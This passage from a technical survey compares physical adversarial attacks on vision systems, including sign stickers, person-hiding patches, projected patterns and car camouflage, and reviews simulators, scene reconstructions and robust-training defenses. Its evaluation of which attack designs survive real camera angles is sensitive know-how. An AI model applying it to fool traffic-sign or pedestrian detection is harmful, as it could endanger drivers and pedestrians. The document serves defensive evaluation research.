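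*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes two other trials on cars, which targeted different parts of the system. In one, markings on the road caused Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. The other tested a translucent patch on a Tesla Model X.

### What a car remembers between frames

Morgulis and colleagues recorded the car's final output from its internal data network. That output already reflects whatever the car does to combine frames, so their figure of 40% of signs cannot be compared with a percentage of video frames.

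The drive-by result for RP2 illustrates the difference. Suppose a car bases its decision on nine frames, and the attack has an independent 84.8% chance of fooling the classifier in each one. If the car takes a majority vote, the attack succeeds more than 99% of the time, but if one correct reading is enough for the car to store the sign, it succeeds only 23% of the time.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign recognition of commercial cars. Some worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, but overall success was much lower than the original papers suggested. They identified the cars' memory for signs, described earlier, as a likely reason. With this memory, whether an attack hides a sign can depend on the distances at which it works least well.

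Tracking objects between frames has a similar effect. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes a car harder to attack, but carefully designed examples can still deceive it reliably. The paper also proposes raising an alarm when the detections in two frames are inconsistent. An attack that works in most frames may set off the alarm each time it fails. If an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding in each of 30 independent frames, the detector's output switches between right and wrong about five times on average. At 99%, it switches less than once. Real frames are correlated, so the output would switch less often, but a perturbation that does very badly from a few views could still be caught at those views.

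*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether adversarial attacks on signs matter much for road safety. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes far less effort and expertise than making an adversarial sticker. Cars also have to cope with signs that have blown over or were never installed. These are good reasons not to treat a sticker's success rate as an accident rate. They apply less well to fake signs and altered speed limits, where the car receives false information instead of none.

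### Patches on a screen in front of cardboard figures

Bagley and colleagues wanted to keep the rest of the scene the same while comparing patches that hide a person from a detector. They used the screen and cardboard figures described earlier to show one patch after another in the same position. They tested six figures at distances of 2 to 9 meters and at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below.

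They built the patches with EOT, using random rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise. They added a step that grouped neighboring pixels of similar color into clusters and gave each cluster a single color, updating the clusters during optimization. When a camera is far away, nearby colors blend and fine patterns disappear, but larger blocks of color remain. In the 2017 test by Lu and colleagues, the coarser perturbation also worked better at the longer distance.

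In digital tests on YOLOv2, the two clustered patches reduced average precision from 100 to 22 and 16, while an established patch reduced it to 25. Clustering the colors after optimization reduced it only to 31, so clustering helped only when it was part of the optimization.

In the physical tests, the clustered patches lowered the detection score more than the established one at most distances and angles. But the results were erratic, with large jumps between neighboring distances for some figures. The team had expected each patch to work best head-on and get steadily worse to either side, which was only roughly true. The team did not report physical tests on detectors other than YOLOv2 because the results were too poor.

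The curves show distance, horizontal angle and vertical angle separately. A reader can find the worst setting on each curve, but not how a patch would do at a bad combination, such as a long distance and a steep angle. The jumps in the curves also make a single worst setting a poor summary, because it may be due to a reflection or a camera effect that would not recur.

### Generated stop signs at fifteen angles

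Ji and colleagues tested pictures that detectors mistake for stop signs. Two earlier methods, NDDA and MAGIC, produce such pictures by prompting an image generator for unusual stop signs, such as a blue square one. Ji and colleagues trained a list of numbers that acts as a new word in the generator's prompt, so that the resulting pictures would fool a detector from more angles.

The training averages a loss over nine angles between −75 and 75 degrees. The loss at each angle is zero once the detector's confidence reaches 0.8, so only angles with confidence below 0.8 affect the next step.

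The physical test used A4 prints fixed beside a road and photographed at one distance, from 15 angles between −70 and 70 degrees. The table shows average success over five detectors.

| Patches | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| NDDA | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| NDDA with the trained word | 36.0% | 51.8% |
| MAGIC | 26.3% | 22.7% |
| MAGIC with the trained word | 32.5% | 65.9% |

The digital averages correctly predicted that the trained word would help both methods, but not which method would do better physically. MAGIC did better than NDDA in the digital tests and worse in the physical ones, whereas with the trained word it did worse digitally and better physically. Further tests at three sites, with ten patches per method at each, gave the same physical order every time.

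The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the digital and physical tests used different patches and ranges of angles. Physical success also varied by detector, from 28% on YOLOv3 to 90% on RT-DETR for MAGIC with the trained word.

Ji and colleagues also tried optimizing the pixels of a patch directly. The patch worked well at the training angles and on the training detector, but poorly at other angles and on other detectors. The attack averaged over only nine angles, and a patch with thousands of adjustable pixels can apparently fit those nine without working at the angles between them. A max-min attack over the same nine angles could have the same problem.

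*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested three patterns meant to defeat face recognition, both in computer-generated images and painted on 20 people. The patterns ranked in the same order of effectiveness in both tests, but the sizes of their effects differed. With one optimized pattern, average recognition accuracy was 26% in the generated images and 80% on real faces. With the other, it was 69% and 83%. A random pattern had the weakest effect in both tests. With only three patterns, the two orders would agree by chance one time in six.

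### Projected light and the number of views

*VIPA* comes closest to combining the two objectives. It optimizes a projected pattern over 18 simulated camera positions and three classifiers. The gradient comes from the average loss, but a worst-case check determines what the attack does at each step. As long as the lowest confidence over all positions and classifiers is below a threshold, the attack strengthens the pattern. Once every position passes and the visible change has reached its limit, it makes the pattern fainter. The worst view therefore affects how long the attack strengthens the pattern but gets no extra weight in the average loss.

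Han and colleagues tested the patterns on five real scenes, from 20 new camera positions per scene. At each position, they projected every method's patterns in turn, so the views were the same for all methods. *VIPA* succeeded in 74.9% of untargeted trials and 32.0% of targeted ones. CAPAA, an earlier method that optimizes for one camera position, succeeded in 56.9% and 18.8%.

They then changed only the number of positions in the optimization, using three new scenes.

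| Positions in the optimization | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Visible color change, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% | 1.53 |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% | 1.56 |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% | 1.59 |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% | 1.62 |

This is the clearest physical evidence that optimizing over more views makes an attack more successful in new ones. Part of the gain may come from a stronger pattern, since the visible change also rose by 12%. Success also depended on the choice of scenes. With the same method and 18 positions, untargeted success was 90.9% on these three scenes and 74.9% on the original five.

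Because no version of the attack omitted the worst-case check, the experiment cannot show whether the check contributed anything.

### How far the trials separate the two objectives

| Trial | What the attack optimized | Who chose the test views | Worst view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, A4 signs | One view | The researchers, at two distances | Both distances reported |
| Athalye and colleagues | Average | The researchers, by walking around | All photographs shown, but no rate by angle |
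| Eykholt and colleagues | Average | The researchers, then the path of a car | No failures when stationary; average only when driving |
| Morgulis and colleagues | Average, then screening | Set ranges on a screen, then laps of a track | Not reported |
| Bagley and colleagues | Average | The researchers, over set ranges | Visible in curves, one factor at a time |
| Ji and colleagues | Average with a capped loss | The researchers, at 15 set angles | Shown as shades in a chart, with no figure |
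| *VIPA* | Average with a worst-case check | Random sampling by the researchers | Labels shown for some views, with no figure |

These trials establish that optimizing the average over a reasonable range of views is often enough for an attack to work through a real camera. None of them included a max-min attack, so they can't show whether one would have done better with the same objects. The only physical comparison is still the one with MaxOT's printed objects, which was too small to be conclusive.

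A separate question is whether a perturbation's average or worst simulated success better predicts its physical success. Answering this doesn't require a max-min attack. A researcher could take perturbations built in any way, calculate both measures for each, and check which is more closely related to success in photographs. Ji and colleagues photographed 25 patches from each of four methods at 15 angles, which may be enough for a first attempt. But average success was between 23% and 66%, so most patches probably fail completely at some angle. Their worst-angle success rates would then nearly all be zero and couldn't predict anything. Averages over groups of neighboring angles would be more useful.

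The trials also suggest that views may not be the largest source of variation. Results differed by 23 points between the turtle and the baseball, by 16 between the two sets of projector scenes, and by more than 60 between detectors tested on the same printed patches. An attacker could apply a max-min objective to detectors or scenes as well as views, but none of these trials did.

A screen or projector would make it fairly easy to compare EOT and max-min patterns directly, because a fixed camera can photograph one of each seconds apart. The number of pairs of patterns would matter more than the number of photographs. If the difference in success rate between the two patterns in a pair had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it would take about 50 pairs to detect a true average difference of 8 points 80% of the time, with each pair tested over the same preset distances and angles.

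## Tests in simulators and reconstructed scenes

Most of the trials with printed objects used no more than about a hundred views of each object, because someone had to make the object and move a camera around it. Finding an attack's worst view can take thousands of views, some of which are dangerous to test on a road. Instead of running a physical trial, researchers therefore warp a flat patch and paste it onto photographs, place it in a synthetic driving simulator, or add it to a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real place. The random transformations in EOT are also a simple simulator, so simulation errors affect the design of attacks as well as their testing.

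### Warping a flat patch onto photographs

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made *ImageNet-Patch*, a test of this kind. They used EOT to optimize ten patches, each for a different target label, against three networks at once. Each patch covers 5% of the image. They pasted every patch onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs after a random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees and a random shift of up to 68 pixels. Anyone can run the resulting 50,000 images through a new model without optimizing a new attack.

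The patches produced the target label in 26% to 61% of images on the three networks used to design them, but only 2% to 11% on three other ordinary networks. They still caused many untargeted errors on the other three. For example, Inception v3's accuracy fell from 70% to 41%. Pintor and colleagues tested 127 models in all and describe the benchmark as a quick, approximate first check.

The benchmark applies only one random transformation to each pairing of a patch and a photograph, so it estimates average success and can't show whether a patch would work in every position on the same photograph. The patches also keep their original brightness and never tilt away from the camera. Pintor and colleagues did not photograph printed copies, so their results don't show how closely the measured rates match physical ones.

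Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, made the pasted patch more realistic. They labeled 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs and worked out a separate transformation for each sign. Four points on the sign's outline determine how to tilt and stretch the patch, except on triangular signs, which provide only three. Two further numbers adjust the lighting:

new pixel value = α × old pixel value + β

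Here β is the brightness of the sign's dark parts (the 20th percentile of its pixel values), and α is the brightness of its bright parts (the 80th percentile) minus β. If these percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55, α is 0.40. White in the patch then becomes 0.55 and black becomes 0.15, so the patch loses 60% of its contrast.

Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering by photographing 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch. The full perspective transformation placed the patch's corners more accurately than simpler transformations. Its average error was 1.13, compared with 1.72 for shifting and rescaling alone. The check covered the patch's appearance but did not test whether a detector would make the same decision about the real and rendered versions.

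They then compared the benchmark with a simpler test common in earlier work, which pastes one standard drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The table shows the share of signs that the detector missed or mislabeled with a patch, counting only signs it detected without one. The small patch is 10 inches square, and the large attack uses two patches, each 10 by 20 inches.

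| Detector | Small, drawn signs | Small, photographed signs | Large, drawn signs | Large, photographed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

With the small patch, the simpler test overestimated success by 29 to 50 percentage points. It also made YOLOF look much more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN, although the two did about equally badly on photographed signs. Across sign types, Hingun and colleagues found no clear relationship between the success rates in the two tests.

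Without patches, each detector missed almost the same share of signs in both tests (e.g. 20% for Faster R-CNN). A simulation can therefore match reality on clean images and still give very inaccurate results for attacks. Rendering explains only part of the gap, however. The researchers designed one set of patches on the drawings and another on photographed signs, which vary more and are probably harder to attack with a single patch.

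Lighting had a larger effect than geometry. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 points on Faster R-CNN. Adding random color changes or noise to the attack's optimization barely affected its success. A likely reason is that dim light reduces the patch's contrast, which no pattern can fully restore.

### Driving simulators

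A synthetic simulator can place the camera anywhere and repeat a drive exactly. *Talk Proposal* (2019) argued early on for testing attacks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, because it shortens the time between designing a perturbation and trying it in traffic. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes a CARLA test of pedestrians whose patterned shirts are meant to fool a car, a test that would be expensive and dangerous on a road. Researchers can also check in the simulator whether a detection error changes the car's steering or braking.

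A patch tested in a simulator can still be unrealistic. An earlier evaluation pasted patches onto finished CARLA images, much like the flat warping above. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) instead renders the patches inside the simulator, where weather and nearby objects alter their appearance. CARLA's renderer has no usable gradient, so the paper optimizes the attack through a simple perspective warp. An attack may therefore be tested under more realistic conditions than those it was optimized for.

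Detectors can also perform poorly on simulated images. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), the standard versions of two YOLO detectors did worse on CARLA images than on real ones, so the researchers retrained both on CARLA images before attacking them. The results therefore apply to the retrained detectors, whose weaknesses may differ from those of detectors used on real photographs.

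Liu and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons of attack results in CARLA and on a physical object. In CARLA, their car camouflage succeeded 76.8% of the time against the detectors used to design it, 82.1% against a group of convolutional detectors and 80.0% against a group of transformers. On a 1:18 scale model covered in printed film, the corresponding rates were 65.7%, 72.8% and 70.6%. They attribute the drop mainly to differences between the CARLA scenes and the places where they took the photographs.

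The drop was similar for all three groups (9 to 11 points), so the simulator ranked them correctly. But the photographs did not correspond to particular simulated views, so the comparison can't show whether the attack became slightly less effective from every direction or failed completely from a few.

A simulation of a system that acts on what it sees also has to reproduce what happens after a wrong decision. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a large gap between simulated and physical attacks on robots controlled from camera images. Real scenes had more clutter, noise, blur and perspective distortion. The real robot also smoothed its movements, which partly compensated for bad decisions.

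### Reconstructing a real place

*AdvScene*, by Yuan and Zhang, combines a real location with a movable camera. It describes a patch by its *operational envelope*, the set of viewing conditions in which the fixed patch works:

E = {θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Θ is the set of conditions tested, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds in condition θ and 0 if it fails. Each condition consists of nine numbers: three for the direction the camera points, three for its position relative to the object, and three for the zoom, horizontal shift and vertical shift of the image.

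Mean success is the probability that an attack succeeds under a randomly drawn condition. Group success requires the attack to succeed under every condition in the set. A full map of the conditions under which the attack succeeds would therefore provide both measures, and a reader could use it to recalculate the average for a different camera.

The reconstruction uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, semi-transparent colored blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until images rendered from them match a set of photographs. It can then render the scene from new camera positions.

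Adding the patch is harder because the attacker supplies only one image of the object with the patch on it, the *anchor view*. Many arrangements of blobs would reproduce that image. A patch floating in front of a stop sign, for example, could look correct from the anchor view but appear detached from the sign when the camera moves. Yuan and Zhang recolor the existing blobs on the object's surface and add new ones for fine detail. They keep the new blobs close to a plane fitted to the front of the object, and use clean images taken from other positions to penalize changes outside the patch.

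They validated the method on seven scenes, each with one object. Three were road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), and the others were a book, a binder, a laptop and an envelope. For each object, they optimized a targeted patch against a vision transformer, printed it and attached it. Each scene had about 305 photographs on average. For each photograph of the printed patch, they estimated the camera's position and direction and rendered the reconstruction from the same pose.

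For comparison, they warped the flat patch to fit each pose and pasted it onto a clean rendering of the same scene. The two methods therefore differ only in how they add the patch. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Physical | Reconstruction | Flat warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
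| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All views | All angles | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Flat warping overestimated success in close views from the side and underestimated it in head-on views. These errors partly canceled out, so its overall estimate was off by only 6.5 points. Its average absolute error per row was 19 points, compared with 6 for the reconstruction.

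The largest error was in close views beyond 45 degrees, where flat warping predicted 59.9% and the real rate was 0.19%. A rate of 0.19% implies more than 500 photographs for those views, so a small sample can't explain the error. According to Yuan and Zhang, the error arises because flat warping keeps the patch looking too much like its front view, while a real patch loses visible detail when viewed from the side.

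That can't be the whole explanation, because the printed patches had their highest success rate, 66.9%, at 1 to 3 meters and angles beyond 45 degrees. Perhaps some rows consist mostly of photographs of one or two objects whose patches happened to be strong or weak, but the paper does not break the table down by object.

Beyond 3 meters, the reconstruction overestimated success by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction or the camera pose matter more when the object covers few pixels. They therefore base their main conclusions on near and medium distances.

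They also summarize the validation as 99.3% consistency, which is 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates. This figure doesn't measure how often a rendering gave the same result as the matching photograph. Two unrelated sets of outcomes with success rates of 45.3% and 46.0% would also score 99.3%, although only about half of the pairs would agree. The rows of the table are better evidence because they show that the reconstruction captured most of the variation with distance and angle.

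### Which kinds of EOT widen the envelope

Yuan and Zhang then used reconstructions of 59 everyday objects to compare patches built with different amounts of EOT.

| EOT setting | Views per step | Rotation | Shift | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None | None | None | Almost no useful range |
| Weak | 4 | Up to 5° | Up to 3 pixels | 0.95–1.05 | Slightly better |
| Strong | 8 | Up to 20° | Up to 12 pixels | 0.7–1.25 | Much wider range of distances and angles |
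| Very strong | 16 | Up to 30° | Up to 18 pixels | 0.6–1.4 | No consistent gain over strong |

The number of views per step increased along with the range of transformations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The very strong setting used twice as many views per step as the strong one but didn't consistently improve on it, which suggests that the strong setting already covered most of the variation that mattered here.

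They also tested parts of the strong setting separately. Patches trained only on geometric changes worked nearly as well as those trained on the full set when the viewing angle varied, but the full set worked over a wider range of distances. Patches trained only on blur, noise and compression, or only on lower camera resolution, almost never succeeded. Penalties that favored printable colors, smooth patterns or smaller pixel changes had little effect on the envelope.

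These tests took place inside the reconstruction, which does not reproduce printing errors, motion blur or changing light, so they can't measure how much training on such effects would help with a real camera. The emphasis on geometry is also compatible with Hingun and colleagues' finding that lighting had a large effect on how well a finished patch worked, because training on random colors did not make the patch more resistant to lighting.

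These attacks use a capped loss like those described earlier, which gives EOT some of a max-min attack's emphasis on worst-case transformations. Yuan and Zhang did not compare them with a max-min attack.

A wide range of transformations did not make a patch work on other objects. Moving a targeted patch to another object of the same kind, such as from one book to another, reduced its success almost to the rate without a patch. An attacker who wants to reuse a design would have to average over different objects and backgrounds as well as views.

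### Lopsided envelopes on the road

Yuan and Zhang also reconstructed 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving recordings and tried to make two detectors miss the signs. The attack was often more effective when the camera moved to one side of the anchor view than when it moved equally far to the other.

The reason is mostly geometric. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, and the anchor view is already at an angle. Suppose the camera is 11 degrees to the left of head-on. Moving it 30 degrees further left around the sign increases the angle to 41 degrees, and the sign appears at 75% of its full width. Moving it 30 degrees to the right instead puts it only 19 degrees from head-on, and the sign appears at 95%. Moving or turning the camera can also push the sign toward the edge of the picture.

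An EOT distribution that is symmetric around the anchor view therefore includes many views the car will never have. The shape of the envelope also differed between YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, so a patch that works about equally well on both detectors in the anchor view could fail at different points along the same drive.

The driving results are less certain than those for everyday objects. The physical validation used a classifier, not a detector, and the reconstruction was least accurate beyond 3 meters, where a car sees most signs. Each test also changed only one of the nine numbers from the anchor view, with 91 values for each number and three versions with different noise, which gives 2,457 views per scene. The sample is large, but it omits combinations such as a long distance with a steep angle, and the worst view may well be one of those.

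### How simulation error affects an average and a worst case

A simulated average is reliable only if the simulation is accurate for the mix of views being averaged. The physical average over the validation table's three rows under 1 meter, weighted equally, is 31%, but flat warping predicts 56%. The physical average over the three head-on rows, also weighted equally, is 49%, but flat warping predicts 36%. The small overall error thus depended on which photographs the researchers happened to take.

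Simulation error also affects a worst-case search because the search selects views by their simulated results. Suppose 100 views have the same true success rate, and the simulation adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The simulated average would typically be off by about one point, but the highest simulated rate would be about 25 points too high. In practice, neighboring views often share errors, which makes the average less accurate and the bias in the maximum smaller.

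In the validation table, the patches scored highest under flat warping in close views beyond 45 degrees, where the printed patches almost never worked. A defender relying on flat warping would therefore misjudge where the patches are most dangerous. The patches scored lowest under flat warping beyond 3 meters at 15 to 45 degrees, so a max-min attack using it would focus on those views and neglect the close side views where the patches really failed. The reconstruction identified the weakest row correctly.

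This is an inference from the success rates of finished patches. Yuan and Zhang did not run a worst-case search or optimize a max-min attack in either simulation, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

The closest direct test is in *3DB* (2021), which describes a search for ordinary objects and poses that a classifier gets wrong, without any perturbation. The researchers built a 3D model of a real room and chose ten simulated scenes for each object, five that the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They then recreated the scenes in the room, using a phone app to match the camera's position. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right in both the simulated and real scenes or wrong in both. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer.

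Since half of the scenes were simulated failures, at least 70% of those failures must also have occurred in the real room. Simulation error therefore doesn't make such a search useless. But the researchers chose several failures per object rather than the single worst view, and a search that gets closer to the worst case could find more failures that occur only in simulation.

One precaution is to look for a region of harmful views instead of a single one. *ViewFool* (Dong et al., 2022) searches for viewpoints that fool a classifier in neural reconstructions of real objects. It optimizes a distribution of viewpoints and rewards it for spreading out, partly because the reconstruction is imperfect and a real camera can't be placed exactly. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan et al., 2023) finds that harmful viewpoints can form several separate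 regions, and uses a mixture of distributions to cover them.

Spreading the search out helps with errors confined to a few exact poses, but it would not have corrected the flat-warping error, which affected a whole range of close side views. To correct that error, a tester needs photographs from the region the search selects. If the search returns ten suspicious views per object, as in the *3DB* experiment, the tester has to recreate only those ten, whereas checking an average requires photographs from across the distribution.

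## What each objective gives a defender

The defender of an image classifier needs separate tests to learn how often the classifier will fail in ordinary use, whether an attacker who can choose an object's pose will find one that causes an error, and whether a printed sign or painted object will keep fooling the classifier as the camera moves.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the model fail in ordinary use? | Unaltered objects, with each transformation as common as in real use | Average accuracy |
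| Can an attacker cause an error by choosing the pose? | Worst-case transformation search | Share of images classified correctly under every transformation tried |
| Will a fixed object keep fooling the model? | EOT and max-min attacks designed against the model | Attack success in each range of views |

For the third question, the defender should run both attacks, because which is more dangerous depends on how the system combines frames.

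### Training on random or worst-case transformations

Engstrom and colleagues tried two ways of training a model to cope with rotations and shifts. Random augmentation applies one random transformation to each training image at every step. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations per image, runs the model on all of them and trains on the one with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, under one random transformation and under the worst setting in the 775-point grid.

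| Training | CIFAR-10: unaltered | Random | Worst | ImageNet: unaltered | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Random augmentation greatly improved worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 but barely changed it on ImageNet. Worst-of-10 training improved it on both. It also gave higher average accuracy than random augmentation, so in these tests it was the better choice even for a defender who cared only about random transformations. These models are old, and newer ones trained on far more images may gain less.

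On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten percentage points. If a camera captures a mix of unaltered views and random transformations from the grid's range, the augmented model is more accurate than the standard one only when more than about 66% of the views are transformed. A model can therefore have higher average accuracy over uniformly random rotations but do worse in ordinary use, where most views are unaltered.

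Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as standard training. Each step needs ten forward passes to compute the losses and one backward pass to compute the gradient, while a standard step needs one of each. If forward and backward passes take equally long, that is 11 passes instead of two, or 5.5 times the work. By the same calculation, training on the worst of all 775 grid settings would take nearly 400 times the work.

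The protection partly depends on how the training images fill the empty areas that a rotation leaves. A CIFAR-10 model trained with black borders had a worst-case accuracy of 60% on test images with black borders, but 41% on test images with mirrored borders. Training on both kinds gave 57% on black borders and 53% on mirrored ones. Photographs from a real camera have no such empty areas, so a defender should test with photographs taken from different positions as well as digitally rotated ones.

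Engstrom and colleagues also changed how the model makes its prediction. The system classifies several copies of the input, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and outputs the most common label. With this vote, the best worst-of-10 models reached a worst-case accuracy of 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

Voting works poorly if the model has not learned to handle the transformations. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on unaltered images from 93% to 80%, and the standard MNIST model's worst-case accuracy from 26% to 19%. The rotations used for voting can tilt upright images and can increase an attacker's 30-degree rotation to 45 degrees.

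Random votes also complicate the grid search. If the system draws new copies for each of the 775 settings and has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong vote at each, it will get at least one vote wrong 54% of the time. The search would then count the image as a failure even though no setting is particularly harmful.

### Penalizing a changed prediction

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a consistency penalty to this kind of training. The model's training loss becomes

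loss on the transformed image + λ × difference between the predictions for the original and transformed images

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one measure of the difference between the model's predictions on the original and transformed images. Suppose the model chooses between two labels and gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the transformed image. The divergence is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. The penalty applies even though the model labels both images correctly, so training reduces the difference before a slightly larger rotation causes an error.

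The table shows results for the same 775-point grid on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each value is an average over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10: unaltered | Worst | SVHN: unaltered | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random augmentation with penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
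| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

With the penalty, random augmentation had slightly higher worst-case accuracy than ordinary worst-of-10 training on both datasets, and it took a fraction of the computation. It also beat a network designed to handle shifts, mirror images and quarter turns, which reached 71.6% on CIFAR-10 when trained on random rotations. A defender without the compute to search during training can therefore still get much of the same protection.

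Although gradient search is a poor attack on rotations and shifts, it worked well in training. Five gradient steps per image, combined with a version of the penalty, gave the highest worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, 78.9%. Training probably needs many difficult examples more than the exact worst one. Yang and colleagues still used grid search for the final test.

They also proved that a model can resist rotations and shifts without losing ordinary accuracy. If every transformed version of an image has the same correct label and the training data are unlimited, a model that minimizes the worst-case loss also minimizes the ordinary loss. With finite data, the penalty on worst-of-10 training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 1.4 points, but did not lower it on SVHN, where the original photographs already vary in orientation.

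### Allowing a small share of failures

With pixel perturbations, worst-case training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images much more. In CIFAR-10 tests by Robey and colleagues, that accuracy fell from 94.4% to 84.4%. They therefore aimed for *probabilistic robustness*, which requires the model to be correct on all but a small, stated fraction of the allowed perturbations.

Their training method minimizes the mean over the worst fraction of cases:

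1. For each training image, draw a set of random perturbations and compute the model's loss on each.
2. Adjust a threshold for that image by several gradient steps, so that roughly the chosen fraction of losses lies above it.
3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold.

Their tests used random pixel noise of up to 8/255, not rotations or shifts. They counted an image as a success if the model labeled at least 99% of its noisy versions correctly. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

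| Training | Unaltered | Correct on at least 99% of noisy versions | Under gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Worst pixel changes found by gradient search | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Mean over the worst fraction | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method kept almost all the ordinary accuracy and had the best score at the 1% tolerance. But that tolerance is hard to check with a small sample. If the test draws 100 noisy versions per image and allows one error, an image whose true failure rate is 3% will pass about 19% of the time.

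Robey and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why a small tolerance can reduce accuracy so little. They showed that, for a simple linear problem with d input numbers, the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed tolerance above zero, but not for a tolerance of zero. A random perturbation rarely points in the most harmful direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so typically only about 1/55 of the perturbation's length lies in that direction.

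A rotation and shift together have only three parameters, so this argument gives little reason to expect the same benefit. There is also less need for a compromise, because in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, worst-of-10 training against rotations and shifts lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.3 points and left ImageNet accuracy unchanged.

### Whether worst-case training already does the job

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared these training methods on 229 models and seven datasets. They found that worst-case training usually improved probabilistic robustness as well, while training on random perturbations gave almost no protection against the strongest attacks. A slower method, which targets probabilistic robustness by searching for large failure regions, resisted attacks nearly as well as worst-case training. They suggested that there may be limited practical need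 for separate methods to train for probabilistic robustness. These tests also used pixel noise.

A probabilistic robustness score depends on which images it includes. *PRBench* includes only images that the model labels correctly when unaltered. It argues that Robey and colleagues' code should have done the same, because a model that is consistently wrong about an image is not robust in any useful sense. But the formula in Robey and colleagues' paper compares each prediction with the correct label, so it already counts such an image as a failure.

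The table gives *PRBench*'s results for one network on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third column is the product of the first two and approximates the share of all test images that the network labels correctly in at least 99% of noisy versions.

| Training | Unaltered | At least 99% correct, among images first labeled correctly | At least 99% correct, among all images | Under strongest attack | Seconds per pass through the data |
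|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85% | 0% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89% | 0% | 3 |
| Mean over the worst fraction | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83% | 0% | 61 |
| Worst pixel changes | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82% | 46% | 30 |
| Worst-case search aimed at large failure regions | 86.4% | 98.2% | 85% | 44% | 160 |

Training on the worst pixel changes comes within 0.2 points of the best score in the second column but has the lowest score in the third. A defender who expects only small random noise would do better with random-noise training, which is also ten times as fast. Worst-case training does better if the noise is larger than expected. At a noise level of 0.1, it labels about 81% of all noisy images correctly by the same calculation, compared with 78% for random-noise training.

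In *PRBench*, Robey and colleagues' method took about twice as long as worst-case training, although they claim it needs considerably less computation. Both comparisons depend on settings such as the number of noise samples and gradient steps, so neither holds in general.

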